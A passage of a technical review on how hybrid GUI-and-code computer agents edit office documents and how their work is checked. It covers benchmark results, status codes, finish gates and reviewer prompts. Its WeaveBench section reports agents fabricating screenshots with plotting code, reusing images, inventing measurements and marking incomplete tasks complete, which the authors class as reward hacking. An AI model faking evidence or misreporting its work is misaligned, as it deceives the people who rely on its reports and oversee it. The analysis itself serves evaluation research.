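These are individual reports, and newer versions may have fixed some of the faults. Pinnow's case is the most relevant to the order workbook, where the chart may sit on a different sheet from the new column. A script could fill in all 4,000 values correctly, read them back without finding an error, and still leave the chart without its title.

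Some losses depend on the options a script sets. By default, openpyxl reads a cell's formula, but with `data_only` it reads the value Excel last stored for that cell. This is convenient when a script only needs the totals, but if the script then saves the workbook, those values replace the formulas. This may explain Helfer's missing formulas, although the report doesn't give the code. Unless the script sets `keep_vba`, openpyxl also discards Visual Basic macros.

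The stored values can also be out of date. Because openpyxl doesn't calculate formulas, a script that changes a price and reads the total with `data_only` won't get the new total until a spreadsheet program has recalculated the workbook. The script might then report that its correct edit had no effect.

python-docx, the matching library for Word files, generally preserves the parts of a document it doesn't support when it saves. But if a script assigns new text to a paragraph, the paragraph keeps only its overall style and loses any bold, italics or colour on individual words. A script can avoid this by editing the paragraph's runs, which are stretches of text with the same formatting, though a phrase may be split across several runs.

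Some agents use no such library. A Word document is a ZIP archive of XML files, so an agent can unpack it, edit the XML, and pack it again. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) found failures caused by this method. Even when the edit is correct, the XML library may rename short labels that other parts of the file still refer to by their old names. Word may then fail to open the document, or open it without the change and give no warning.

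Word's own programming interface avoids this problem because the script makes its changes through Word, which then writes the file. HCU's preference for editing inside the application has the same advantage. An agent can still mistake what a command means, though. In one case that Ding and colleagues describe, an agent that was asked to make a scatter chart used code 74, which produces a scatter chart with lines and markers, instead of −4169, the code for a plain one.

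### Overwriting the file while preserving it

Agent S3's prompt gives the code agent two instructions about editing files that are hard to follow together, and marks both as critical. The first is to make "COMPLETE OVERWRITES, not appends", which for documents means replacing all paragraphs or sheets with new content. The second, later in the prompt, is to preserve the original structure, headers and formatting, and to change only the data.

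The first instruction was probably meant to prevent duplicates, though Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't explain it. The code agent works in short steps and redoes an edit if a check fails. A script that appends 12 rows will leave 24 after a second attempt, while a script that rewrites the whole table will still leave 12.

The two instructions are compatible for a plain text file, which has only text to preserve. Read loosely, they can also be compatible for a workbook. Saving with openpyxl always writes a complete new file, so a script that loads a workbook, changes one column and saves it overwrites the file but keeps the contents that openpyxl supports.

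However, the prompt's explanation of an overwrite rules out that reading. A script that replaced every sheet would have to recreate the column widths, number formats, formulas and charts as well as the values. In Word, replacing the text of every paragraph through python-docx would strip the formatting from individual words throughout the document, even if the user had only asked to correct one date.

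A narrower rule would prevent duplicates without this risk. The agent could overwrite text files completely, but in office documents it would write only to the cells or paragraphs that the request covers, always at fixed positions. Running the script twice would then give the same result as running it once.

As a safeguard, the prompt requires the code agent to inspect values, number formats and styles before and after each change and compare them. But the prompt also recommends openpyxl and python-docx as libraries that preserve formatting, and an agent will probably use the same library to make a change and to check it. If openpyxl never loaded the shapes in a workbook, the comparison won't show that they have disappeared.

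### How often models damage documents

Several teams measured document damage in 2026. Their results differ widely, mainly because they tested different lengths of work on different kinds of document.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, report the most severe losses. They gave 19 models real text documents from 52 fields, along with edits that can be undone. In one, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. The score after $k$ edits is

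$$RS@k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k/2$ of these round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, calculated by a program written for that type of document.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, an average loss of about a quarter of the content. Roughly 80% of that loss came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points, compared with the 1.4% or so per edit that an even spread would give. An agent can therefore make several clean edits and then ruin a large part of the file in the next one.

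Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest ones mostly left the content in place but introduced errors. A missing page is easier to notice than a wrong amount in a ledger that still has the right number of entries.

In the main test, the models had no tools and wrote out each edited document in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for running code and for reading and writing files. All four did worse with the tools, with GPT-5.4 falling from 71.5% to 68.3%. This doesn't show that editing by script is more harmful than rewriting, because GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote the files out directly for 49%. The tool setup was also basic, and the team had deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do, such as filling a discount column.

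Single edits do much less harm. Ding and colleagues asked agents to correct the formatting of one object in a real Word document, such as a heading or a table. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to infer the right formatting from the rest of the document, 89.6% of its outputs changed nothing else that the test checked. The other 10.4% (about 29 of 280) altered text, spread formatting to unrelated objects, or changed their structure.

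*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found even less damage of this kind with a newer model. Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1% of 642 Word editing cases, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people. Of its failures, 59 were valid documents that contained errors, and only five of those (less than 1% of all cases) involved changing the wrong thing or making an unrequested change. More often, the agent changed the right object but gave it the wrong setting or structure.

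The newer model probably explains only part of the improvement. Park and colleagues built their test documents to contain little beyond what each edit needed, so there was less to damage than in a real report. Other systems also had more basic failures. GPT-5.6 in Codex, for example, produced no document or an invalid one in 18.4% of cases.

Results get worse again when edits depend on each other. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, Word files, presentations and PDFs, and checked both the requested change and what should have stayed the same. The best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 67.1%. On Excel tasks, the average for all systems fell from 43.3% when a task combined a few edits to 5.8% when it involved a longer workflow in one workbook. On long PDF tasks, the average was 23.3%. These averages include many small models, so they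 understate what the best agents can do. The gap between formats is consistent with how edits affect each one, since pages in a PDF are largely independent, while a mistake in one spreadsheet formula can spread through the whole workbook.

Jiang and colleagues identify "destructive editing" as one of three main types of failure. It covers broken formulas, styles, validation rules and tables. An even more common type was output that looked plausible but failed a requirement of the task, such as a fixed number where the cell needed a formula. *MBABench* (2026), a test of finance tasks, reports that ChatGPT Pro and agents that work inside Excel also enter fixed numbers in place of formulas, which makes the workbooks hard to edit.

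An agent looking at the screen would miss much of this damage. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 pictures of the pages before and after a formatting change, with a checklist of 81 properties that might differ. When the model marked a property as changed, it was right 74% of the time, but it found only 35% of the changes. It often missed differences in font and spacing, even with both versions side by side, which an agent usually doesn't have.

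Some differences aren't visible. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent that types "1." and "2." in front of paragraphs instead of creating a numbered list. The page looks correct until someone inserts a new item and the numbers below it stay the same.

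## How code work is reported and checked

A document can look right on the screen, pass the test in the script that edited it, and still be wrong. Whether the agent notices the error depends on what its code-writing part reports and how another part checks that report.

### One code call from start to finish

Suppose the user of the workbook with 4,000 orders wants a column with each order's value after discount. In Agent S3, the GUI agent calls the code agent, which works in a loop of up to 20 steps. At step $k$, it has this information:

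$$c_k = (I, o_t, F_{1:k-1}), \qquad F_k = (\text{status}_k, \text{return code}_k, \text{stdout}_k, \text{stderr}_k)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, and $o_t$ is the screenshot from the moment of the call, the only one the code agent gets. Each $F$ is the feedback from one earlier script: its status, exit code, printed output and error messages.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues prompt the code agent to work in small steps: find the file, inspect it, change it, and verify the change. For the orders, the agent might find the workbook's path, print the headings and a few rows, fill the new column, and then reopen the file to count the filled cells.

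Before finishing, the code agent must print the contents of every file it changed. For large text files, the prompt suggests printing the first 50 lines. It includes no command for workbooks, but if the agent prints only the first 50 rows of a 4,000-row workbook, most of its work will be missing from the record.

The code agent then ends the session by returning DONE or FAIL. If it has returned neither after 20 steps, the harness stops it and records BUDGET_EXHAUSTED.

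### What the status codes record

When the code agent writes DONE, the harness ends the loop without testing the file, so DONE shows only that the code agent believes it has finished. The GUI agent's prompt describes DONE inconsistently, first as "success" and a few lines later as the code agent stopping early, "believing the task was completed through code".

The second explanation is accurate. The code agent reports that the task is done based on what its own scripts printed. If it applied the discount to the wrong orders, it can still count 4,000 filled cells and return DONE.

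FAIL also records a belief, in this case that code can't do the task. Of the three, only BUDGET_EXHAUSTED records something the harness measured, but it doesn't show how much of the work is finished. The code agent may have made the right edit and run out of steps while printing the result.

The status codes don't show what state the file is in. Suppose the task is to raise every price by 20%, and the code agent changes 1,500 rows before returning FAIL. Under Agent S3's prompt, the GUI agent must then finish the task by clicking. If it raises the whole column, those 1,500 prices go up twice, so it needs to inspect the file as carefully after FAIL as after DONE.

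### What the GUI agent receives

When the session ends, a summariser, which is a separate model call, describes what the scripts did and what the GUI agent should inspect. The complete handoff report contains:

- the task or subtask that the code agent worked on
- the number of steps it took and the number it was allowed
- the status code
- the summary, with a list of things to check
- every script and its output

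The GUI agent also gets a new screenshot. The paper gives specific examples of things to check, such as opening `report.csv` and looking for 12 new rows.

The summariser must write "without making judgments about success or failure". The paper doesn't explain why, but the summariser works from the record of the code session and doesn't check the application itself. If it reported that the edit had succeeded, it would be repeating the code agent's conclusion, and the GUI agent might mistake this for independent confirmation.

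The same prompt also includes an instruction to state whether the task "appears complete", which is hard to do without judging success. The summariser can come close to following both instructions by describing what has and hasn't been done, for example by writing that the new column has 4,000 values and that no script has made a chart.

Even a neutral summary can lead the GUI agent to check the wrong things. The list of checks comes from the scripts, so it mostly covers what the code agent meant to do. If the code agent gave the discount to the wrong group of customers, the list might include a check that the column is full, which would pass despite the error.

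### Checking on the screen

Agent S3's GUI agent must check code work with GUI actions before it finishes, and must "NEVER trust code agent output alone". Calc reads the file independently of the Python library that wrote it, so the GUI agent may notice a missing shape or a formula error that the library's own test would miss.

Checking an edit can also take the GUI agent more actions than having it made. A whole code session counts as one of the GUI agent's actions, however many scripts it runs. To check the result, the GUI agent has to close and reopen Calc, find the right sheet and scroll, and each action counts against the task's step limit. The screen shows perhaps forty rows at a time, so inspecting all 4,000 orders would take about a hundred screens, and in practice the GUI agent can only check a sample.

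### StateAct's independent final check

When the main agent in StateAct tries to finish, a separate checker examines the saved result. Yang and colleagues call this checker the finish gate. It gets the user's instruction word for word and can run shell commands, read files and query web pages. It has no access to the main agent's history, plan or reasons for finishing, and it has no list of expected values.

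This separation exists because earlier research found that judge models tend to agree with the account they are given. The gate also has to find the file or application data named in the task, and can't accept a correct copy that the main agent saved somewhere else. If the gate rejects the result, it reports the problem and the main agent tries to fix it, for up to three rounds.

In one run, the task was to import 14 events into a calendar. The file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the gate checked the calendar's own data and found only eight. In another run, the gate recalculated the status of 40 sales leads and rejected one because the main agent had relied on an outdated record. The main agent found a newer email, corrected the status, and got full credit.

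The overall results are much weaker than these examples suggest. Of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, 105 reached the gate.

| Final decision by the gate | Full credit from the benchmark | Less than full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The gate accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results. Only 29% of the results it accepted earned full credit, compared with 28% of all the results that reached it, so its approval was almost no evidence that a task was completely correct. Many of the imperfect results earned partial credit, though, and some had failed for reasons no check could fix, such as ambiguous instructions.

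Yang and colleagues attribute most of the missed errors to wrong values and faulty reasoning. The gate works from the same sources as the main agent and often interprets them the same way, so it reaches the same wrong answer even when it can't see the main agent's explanation.

The gate is better suited to catching structural faults, such as a missing file, unsaved work or a result in the wrong place. It still accepted 14 results with faults that such a check could have caught. The table doesn't show how many other faults of this kind the main agent fixed after the gate rejected a result. The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of those ended with full credit.

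Without the gate, StateAct's Partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%, and it earned full credit on 25 tasks instead of 29. That drop in Partial is about as large as the unexplained difference between the nearly identical StateAct variants described earlier. The gate probably helps, since some rejections led to real corrections, but one run of each version isn't enough to measure how much.

### Matching the evidence to the result

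HCU's base policy has the agent choose a check according to what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues list seven kinds of result:

| Result | Evidence the agent needs |
| --- | --- |
| A file | open the saved version and parse its contents |
| A specific value in an application | query the application for its current value |
| Appearance, layout or an image | take a full-size screenshot |
| A setting or default | read the setting again, or create a new object that should use it |
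| A change on a web page | reload and look at the page or record |
| A behaviour | try it once |
| Something the user should see at the end | look at the window as the user will see it |

Settings have their own row because a settings dialog may show a change that hasn't taken effect. For example, the dialog may show a new default font while new documents still use the old one, so creating a document is a better test than looking at the dialog again.

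The policy also states that "accepted input is not evidence". In one recorded run, the agent typed a vaccine's name into a search field through AX. HCU warned that it hadn't verified delivery to the intended target, but it also returned the field's new contents, which matched the name and were the evidence that the typing had worked.

Because that text came back with the action, the agent didn't need a separate step to check it. An agent can also put its checks inside a group of actions. For example, in one call it can click Export, wait for the Export window, type a filename, press Enter, and wait for the window to close. If the Export window never appears, HCU stops before typing. Even if the window closes, the agent still has to open the exported file to check its contents.

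In the earlier test of the HCU skill, GPT-5.4 used one form of check built into its calls in 290 of 1,083 runs with the skill, compared with two runs without it. With the skill, it also made fewer separate calls only to observe after an action, 1,258 compared with 1,553.

Under the policy, the agent should also stop checking once it has the right kind of evidence for every requirement, without extra restarts or demonstrations. This saves steps, but only works if the agent has identified every requirement. HCU has no separate checker like StateAct's, so a model that misunderstands a request also decides what evidence would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues didn't test these evidence rules separately from the rest of HCU.

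### A wrong number and a badly placed chart

Two errors in the order workbook show where each method helps. Suppose the script has entered the full price in row 2,900, which a filter hides, for a customer who should get a discount. Suppose it has also placed the monthly chart over a paragraph that explains the discounts.

None of the papers tested these two errors together, so the results and costs below are estimates based on how each check works.

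| Check | Wrong number in the hidden row | Chart covering the text | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S3, on the screen | probably missed, unless the agent removes the filter and finds the row | found if the agent scrolls to the chart | roughly four to eight GUI actions to reopen the workbook and look around |
| StateAct's gate | found if its own calculation gives a different answer | probably missed | a separate session of several model turns, plus any repairs |
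| HCU's evidence rules | found if the agent recalculates the values, missed if it only reads them back | found in the screenshot | about one script and one screenshot, or less if an earlier call already returned the evidence |

The filter doesn't stop a script from finding the row, because the row is still in the file. But if the script writes the wrong value there, reading it back will only confirm that the wrong value was saved. A useful check has to recalculate the value from the order or look for signs of an error, such as rows where a discount applies but the final price equals the original one.

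Whether a check catches the error also depends on its cause. If the script skipped the row because someone had typed "10%" as text, a new calculation might handle the text correctly and expose the mistake. If the agent misunderstood who qualifies for a discount, both StateAct's gate and HCU's agent could make the same mistake. HCU's policy of accounting for every source item when adding up data would help with the skipped row but not with the misread discount rule.

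The workbook file records the chart's position, so a script could check whether the chart overlaps cells that contain text. Yang and colleagues' view that code doesn't help with visual results is therefore slightly too pessimistic in this case. But the gate would catch the overlap only if it ran that test, whereas the overlap is obvious in a screenshot. A script would have more trouble detecting a legend that covers one of the chart's own labels, because that depends on how Calc draws the chart.

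The reliable check that takes the least work would combine a script that recalculates all 4,000 values with a screenshot of the finished chart. HCU's rules come closest, since they call for both. Agent S3 could also do both, because its GUI agent can call the code agent again, but its prompt requires only the on-screen check.

### Confirming a click from the command line

Code can also check work that an agent has done by clicking. WeaveBench (Li et al.) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to make 12 Linux desktop settings match a written policy and provide screenshots as evidence. A script first compared the settings with the policy and found ten of them wrong.

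The agent opened a graphical settings editor and selected the option that controls desktop animations. It turned off "Use default value", chose "False", and clicked Apply. It then took a screenshot and ran `gsettings get`, which reads a stored setting. The command returned `false`, confirming that the change had been saved.

The agent had good reason to run this short extra command to read the stored value. A settings editor with an Apply button can display a choice that it hasn't yet stored, and a screenshot may not make the difference clear.

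The agent then changed other settings with a script, which was faster than clicking through each one. A final comparison showed all 12 settings at the required values, and another screenshot recorded them in the editor. The run scored 0.92.

The command and the editor both show what the system has stored, but not whether windows have stopped animating. That would be enough for a task about policy settings, but if the user had complained about distracting animations, HCU's rule for behaviours would have the agent open a window and watch whether it animates.

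In another WeaveBench run, the agent had a stronger way to check a number. Before submitting an insurance form, it read the code behind the form and calculated that the premium should be 2,329.29 yuan, and the website returned the same amount. Because the website did its own calculation, a mistake in the entered details or in the agent's arithmetic would probably have produced a mismatch. A discount column usually has no second calculation to compare with, unless the user can supply a known total.

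### Stopping early and inventing evidence

In WeaveBench, Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and put 18.0% of them under "premature halt", where an agent stops although it could have continued. WeaveBench didn't measure how often agents falsely report that they have finished, and this is its closest category.

An agent can stop early and still report what it left undone. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to play a word game and produce six files. It stopped with four missing and about 160 steps left, but wrote in its report that the screenshots and the log were missing. It then marked the task as complete, so anyone who read only the final status would have been misled.

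In 17.6% of the benchmark's failed runs, the main fault was that the agent had generated a picture instead of capturing it from the application. That is about 305 runs, or 14% of the 2,209 that Li and colleagues analysed. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't open the astronomy program DS9, so it drew the images with a Python plotting library and saved them under the filenames required for DS9 screenshots.

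These agents had explicit instructions not to do this. The prompt listed forbidden methods and acceptable ways to take screenshots, and it allowed the agent to leave a short note if it couldn't capture one. An agent that left a note would lose only the points for that picture, but one that fabricated a screenshot could fail the whole task.

Li and colleagues count generated pictures as reward hacking, along with made-up measurements, reused screenshots and code used in place of a required GUI action. Reward hacking accounted for 35.2% of failures across the three models and 46% of GPT-5.5's. Only about 30% of these cases followed a real obstacle in the environment, such as a missing program.

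A less serious fault was checking only that a file existed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved a puzzle game correctly but took the required screenshots after the game window had closed. It listed the files but didn't open them to check that the game was visible. Two of the three screenshots were identical. HCU's rules would have required it to look at the screenshots, since their contents were part of the task.

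Four GPT models had pass rates 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points higher when the judge was given only the final files than when it could also inspect the run's history and look for shortcuts. Fabrication may not explain the whole difference, because the judge with the history also had more evidence of ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.5 judged every model, including itself, and a co-author spot-checked its decisions.

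The run's history can settle cases that the files leave unclear. In a circuit-board task, GPT-5.5 captured a genuine 3D view of the board and then needed a second view from another angle. The folder ended up with both required images, each showing the correct program, but the command log showed that the agent had made the second by copying the first.

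## Telling an intended change from an error

While Agent S3 works on a task, a separate model call checks whether the run is on track and passes its assessment to the GUI agent. The call's input is the task description and, for every step so far, a screenshot and the GUI agent's reasoning and action. The instructions for this call are the reflection prompt.

Code makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the cancelled orders from a workbook of 4,000 orders. The code agent removes 600 rows, and the GUI agent closes and reopens Calc. In the screenshots, Calc disappears and comes back with 3,400 rows, but no rows are ever selected or deleted on screen. A reviewer that didn't know about the code agent could easily conclude that Calc had crashed and lost data.

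Changes to settings can look just as abrupt. Li and colleagues describe the WeaveBench run with 12 desktop settings, in which a single command switched the desktop's colour scheme to dark, with no click that would account for the change.

### A warning against false alarms

In the prompt for Agent S3's reviewer, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that files with unexpected content, applications that close and reopen, and documents with fewer lines "may be LEGITIMATE results of code agent execution, not errors or corruption". They repeat the warning about modified files and restarted applications near the end of the prompt.

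The warning is meant to keep the reviewer from reporting a correct change as an error. That mistake could lead the GUI agent to press undo, restore an older copy, or redo the whole job by clicking.

The reviewer has to choose one of three verdicts:

- The run isn't going to plan. The reviewer explains why and encourages the GUI agent to change its action, without suggesting a specific one.
- The run is going to plan, and the GUI agent should continue.
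- The task is complete.

The reviewer has no verdict for cases where it can't tell an intended change from an error. It will probably choose "going to plan" then, because the warning favours an innocent explanation and the prompt describes the first verdict mainly in terms of repeated actions without progress.

The prompt's one test for an unexpected change is whether it fits the task. Losing 600 rows fits a request to delete cancelled orders but not a request to make the headings bold, so in the second case the reviewer should raise an alarm despite the warning.

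The reviewer may have to apply this test without seeing what the code agent did. The GUI agent gets the code agent's scripts and their output, but the paper doesn't state that the reviewer does, and the reflection prompt lists only screenshots, reasoning and desktop actions. If that list is complete, the reviewer learns about the code mostly from what the GUI agent writes about it, including anything the GUI agent misunderstood in the handoff report.

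### The run that did the work twice

One of the paper's case studies shows the kind of mistake the warning addresses. In two runs of the same task, the user asked Agent S3 to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one run, the GUI agent checked the code agent's work, recognized that it was correct, and finished at the third step. In the other, the GUI agent failed to confirm the change, decided that the code agent had failed, and started to hide the rows itself.

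The paper doesn't explain why the second run missed the change. Calc may still have been showing its older copy of the document, or the GUI agent may have misread the new one. Hidden rows are easy to mistake for deleted ones. The difference shows in the row numbers, which jump from 4 to 7 if a script hides rows 5 and 6 but stay consecutive if it deletes them.

In this case the GUI agent made the mistake, and its prompt lacks the reviewer's warning. The prompt does include the reminder to reopen applications and the rules described earlier about distrusting code output and finishing by clicking. So the GUI agent, which can overwrite the work, has instructions that lean towards suspicion, while the reviewer's lean towards acceptance.

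The judge model that compares finished runs then chose the wrong one. For each step, another model call describes what changed between the screenshots taken before and after the action, and the judge compares these descriptions rather than the full runs. When the code agent does everything in one step, there is very little text to compare. The judge chose the run that redid the work by hand, which had produced a longer and more convincing account.

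Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found this case while checking the judge's mistakes. They had ten GPT-5 runs for each of the 361 OSWorld tasks and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Tasks left |
| --- | --- |
| All tasks | 361 |
| At least one run succeeded and at least one failed, so the judge's choice mattered | 159 |
| The judge picked a run that OSWorld's script had marked as failed | 35 |
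| People agreed that the judge's choice was wrong | 12 |

In the other 23 of the 35 cases, people accepted the judge's choice. The paper attributes these disagreements to OSWorld's scripts, which check for one predefined solution even when a task has several.

Of the 12 real mistakes, eight came from errors in the step descriptions. In one photo-editing task, for example, the model recorded a colour setting of −17 as 17. The other four were the handoff failures mentioned earlier.

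This count leaves out runs that the judge rejected and every task on which all ten runs failed. The paper's figures imply that there were about 75 such tasks.

### When the warning excuses real damage

A reviewer that expects files to change may also accept a change it should have stopped. For example, the prompt lists shorter documents as a possibly legitimate result, but they are also one of the most common signs of lost data.

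Checking whether a change fits the task catches damage only if the damage looks different from the requested change. Suppose a user has a log with 200 rows and asks the agent to keep only the entries from 06:00 to 12:00. Afterwards the log has 48 rows. A correct filter would shorten the log, but so would a script that stopped partway through writing the file, so the shorter log would pass the check in either case.

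Some simple arithmetic shows how little the reviewer learns from the number 48. All the probabilities and row counts in this example are illustrative. Before looking at the result, the reviewer believes that the filter worked with 90% probability and that the write stopped early with 10%, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The row count changes these odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid 48)}{P(\text{truncated} \mid 48)} = \frac{P(48 \mid \text{correct})}{P(48 \mid \text{truncated})} \times \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{truncated})}$$

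The first fraction on the right compares how likely each explanation is to leave exactly 48 rows. If the reviewer doesn't know how many entries fell between 06:00 and 12:00, it might put both probabilities at 2%. The fraction is then 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

A count from the original log is much more useful. If the original had 48 entries in that period, a correct filter will leave 48, while a truncated write still has only a 2% chance of doing so. The fraction becomes 1/0.02, or 50, and the odds in favor of a correct filter rise to 450 to 1. If the original had 61, a correct filter would have left all 61, so 13 entries are missing.

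Even if the count matches, the file may contain the wrong rows. If the log starts at midnight, a truncated write might have kept the first 48 rows, all from the early morning. Comparing the entries or checking the first and last times in the file would reveal this. The agent also has to decide whether to include an entry stamped exactly 12:00, since this could change the expected count by one.

The filter in this example comes from Agent S3's prompts. Their sample instructions from the code agent to the GUI agent describe a file filtered to the same six hours and include a check that it "contains X records", but the prompts don't specify where X should come from. If the code agent counts the rows in the finished file, X will be 48 and the GUI agent's check will pass whether or not the filter worked. X is independent evidence only if the code agent counts the matching rows in the original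 file, either before overwriting it or from a copy.

### What a mistake costs in each direction

The reviewer's best response also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a change is an error, $L$ the cost of missing it, and $C$ the cost of checking a change that turns out to be fine. A check is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{L + C}$$

If missing the damage would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check (again an illustrative figure), the agent should check whenever $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the log example, $p$ is still 10% after the reviewer has seen the 48 rows, so it should ask for a check even though the filter was probably correct.

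This calculation assumes that the check is harmless, as counting rows in a copy of the original is. But Agent S3's reviewer can't request a check. If it is uncertain, it can only declare the run off track and encourage the GUI agent to act differently, which may lead the GUI agent to redo correct work. Such a false alarm can cause damage as well as waste time, which makes $C$ much larger.

### How another hybrid agent reviews code work

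*OS-Symphony* (2026) describes a hybrid agent similar in design to Agent S3. Its code agent also works without seeing the screen as it changes, and the paper notes that the agent's edits can appear as "abrupt GUI mutations". The reviewer's prompt includes a separate verdict for faulty code work, but doesn't tell the reviewer to expect such changes.

The reviewer gets the user's request, a summary of each earlier step, selected screenshots, the agent's latest output and the latest screenshot. If the run is off track, the reviewer must name the type of error. "Code Error" applies when the latest screenshot, taken after a call to the code agent, shows that the code agent's work is wrong.

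A specific verdict clarifies the reviewer's objection but doesn't improve the evidence behind it. If Calc is still showing its old copy of the file, the latest screenshot will make it look as if correct code failed. OS-Symphony's main agent has instructions to recover from a Code Error by continuing with GUI actions, so a false alarm could lead it to repeat the hidden-rows mistake.

In the paper's full OSWorld run with GPT-5, the reviewer labeled about 76% of the 6,131 steps normal. It reported 1,164 GUI errors and 20 code errors. The low code error count doesn't show that the code was usually right, because the agent took far more GUI actions and the reviewer may have missed some faulty edits.

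People then checked 100 of the steps that the reviewer had marked as GUI errors. About 90 contained a real error, and the rest were false alarms. They didn't check the steps marked as code errors. They also didn't check the steps that the reviewer had approved, so the rate of missed damage is unknown for both GUI and code actions.

The paper gives an example of each kind of mistake. In one run, the mouse pointer covered a correct new entry, "T1", and the reviewer reported that the edit had failed. In another, the agent had right-aligned only part of the text, and the reviewer didn't notice. The reviewer made both mistakes because it relied on a picture for something a script could have read from the document.

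A reviewer that sees only the last few steps may be no better than none. With GPT-5 Mini, *OS-Symphony* reports a score of 54.01% with such a reviewer and 54.38% without one. The full version, which also had summaries of earlier steps and selected screenshots, raised the score to 58.05% but increased the number of tokens per task from 535,000 to 900,000. These tests covered all kinds of errors, not just code changes.

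The prompts in *VLAA-GUI* (2026) set a stricter rule for finishing, under which the verdict DONE requires "SPECIFIC VISIBLE EVIDENCE" for every success criterion. This would stop an agent from accepting a code change just because it sounds plausible. But code often changes things that never appear on the screen, such as a hidden sheet or a setting stored on disk. If applied literally in those cases, the rule would keep the agent working after it had finished the task.

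### Evidence that can separate the two

A reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the change were wrong. In the log example, assume that the original had 61 matching entries and the new file has 48. Four kinds of evidence would help in different ways:

| Evidence | What it shows about the log | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A record of who changed what | the code agent's script wrote the file | whether the script wrote the right rows |
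| A comparison of the file before and after | which 152 rows disappeared, and their times | whether the user wanted those rows removed |
| An expected result stated in advance | the file should have 61 rows but has 48 | a misunderstanding that also affected the expected result |
| A list of what must not change | whether the headings, columns and remaining entries are intact | anything that isn't on the list |

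#### A record of who changed what

The record helps most in preventing false alarms. In the hidden-rows case, the GUI agent would have seen from it that a script had just hidden those rows, so the sensible next step was to reopen the file and look again. The record is much less useful for catching damage, because the code agent makes both the correct edits and the faulty ones. Agent S3's warning has the same weakness, since it encourages the GUI agent to be less suspicious of a change when the code agent was involved.

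*LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) describes an agent that can combine clicks, shell commands and calls to an application's own programming interface in one step. The agent states a subgoal before acting. Afterwards, a model call compares the outcome with the intended effect and records progress, no change or an error. This reviewing call receives the results of shell commands and application calls, so it doesn't have to infer them from the screen. If a sequence of actions stops early, the agent gets no credit for the actions it never ran.

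With the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, LocalLSTC scored 47.6% on OSWorld, while four other systems, including Agent S3 and CoAct-1, averaged 35.2%. LocalLSTC also plans and manages its memory differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra evidence contributed.

#### A comparison before and after

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that their judge did better when it read descriptions of what had changed at each step than when it worked from individual screenshots. With ten GPT-5 Mini runs per task, the judge reached 60.2% from descriptions of changes, 56.8% from descriptions of individual screenshots, and 56.0% from the screenshots alone.

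That comparison used pictures, so it showed little of the code agent's work. A script can make the same comparison on a file, row by row. If all 152 missing rows have times outside the requested period, the filter removed only what it should have. If 13 of them fall within that period, between 06:00 and 12:00, the reviewer can identify exactly which rows to restore.

#### A result stated in advance

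An expected result is most useful when the agent writes it down before the edit, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why 48 rows must be right. In Yang and colleagues' *GUI-HARVEST*, the system had to record a prediction before testing each harness edit, which might be that the agent would deal with an open save dialog before declaring success. Another model call then judged the prediction to be supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

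A version that dropped the predictions and kept any edit that passed the score checks raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on the test tasks by 6.3 points, compared with 10.2 points for the version with predictions. This supports writing down predictions, although each figure comes from a single optimization process. The predictions were also about an agent's behaviour, and nobody has run the same comparison for edits to users' files.

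#### A list of what must not change

The same system had to list what each edit must leave intact. For the log, the list might include the column headings, the order and wording of the remaining entries, and every other file in the folder. A truncated write can easily pass these checks, because the entries it keeps may be unchanged. The list is better at catching a script that filters correctly but also reformats every date.

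Checking all these kinds of evidence together still won't catch every error. After several rounds of improvement, Yang and colleagues found that in many of the remaining failures, the action worked as intended but on the wrong object. Both the screenshots and the logs could look valid. If the user has two log files and the agent filters the wrong one, the result may still match its prediction of 61 rows. Only a check that starts from the user's request would find the mistake.

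### Changes that someone else made

Agent S3's reflection prompt gives the code agent as the explanation for unexpected changes. On a real computer, the user may also be working in the same document, a cloud service may replace a file with a newer version, or an application may update itself. The prompt doesn't include these possibilities, so the reviewer could credit the code agent with an edit it never made.

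OS-Symphony's published prompts don't cover the user's edits either, and one of their rules could make the problem worse. If something goes wrong in a document, the main agent should press Ctrl+Z and, if that fails, close the file without saving and reopen it. This is reasonable when the agent caused the problem. But if the user has just corrected a price, Ctrl+Z may remove the correction, and closing without saving will discard any other unsaved work. The agent can't ask the user first because another rule forbids it to interact with them.

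The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to deal with this, because they run the agent in a virtual machine that nobody else uses, so almost every change comes from the agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues mention one exception. When several copies of the agent attempt a task in parallel, they may share an online mailbox or shopping cart. An unexpected item in the cart could then come from another copy.

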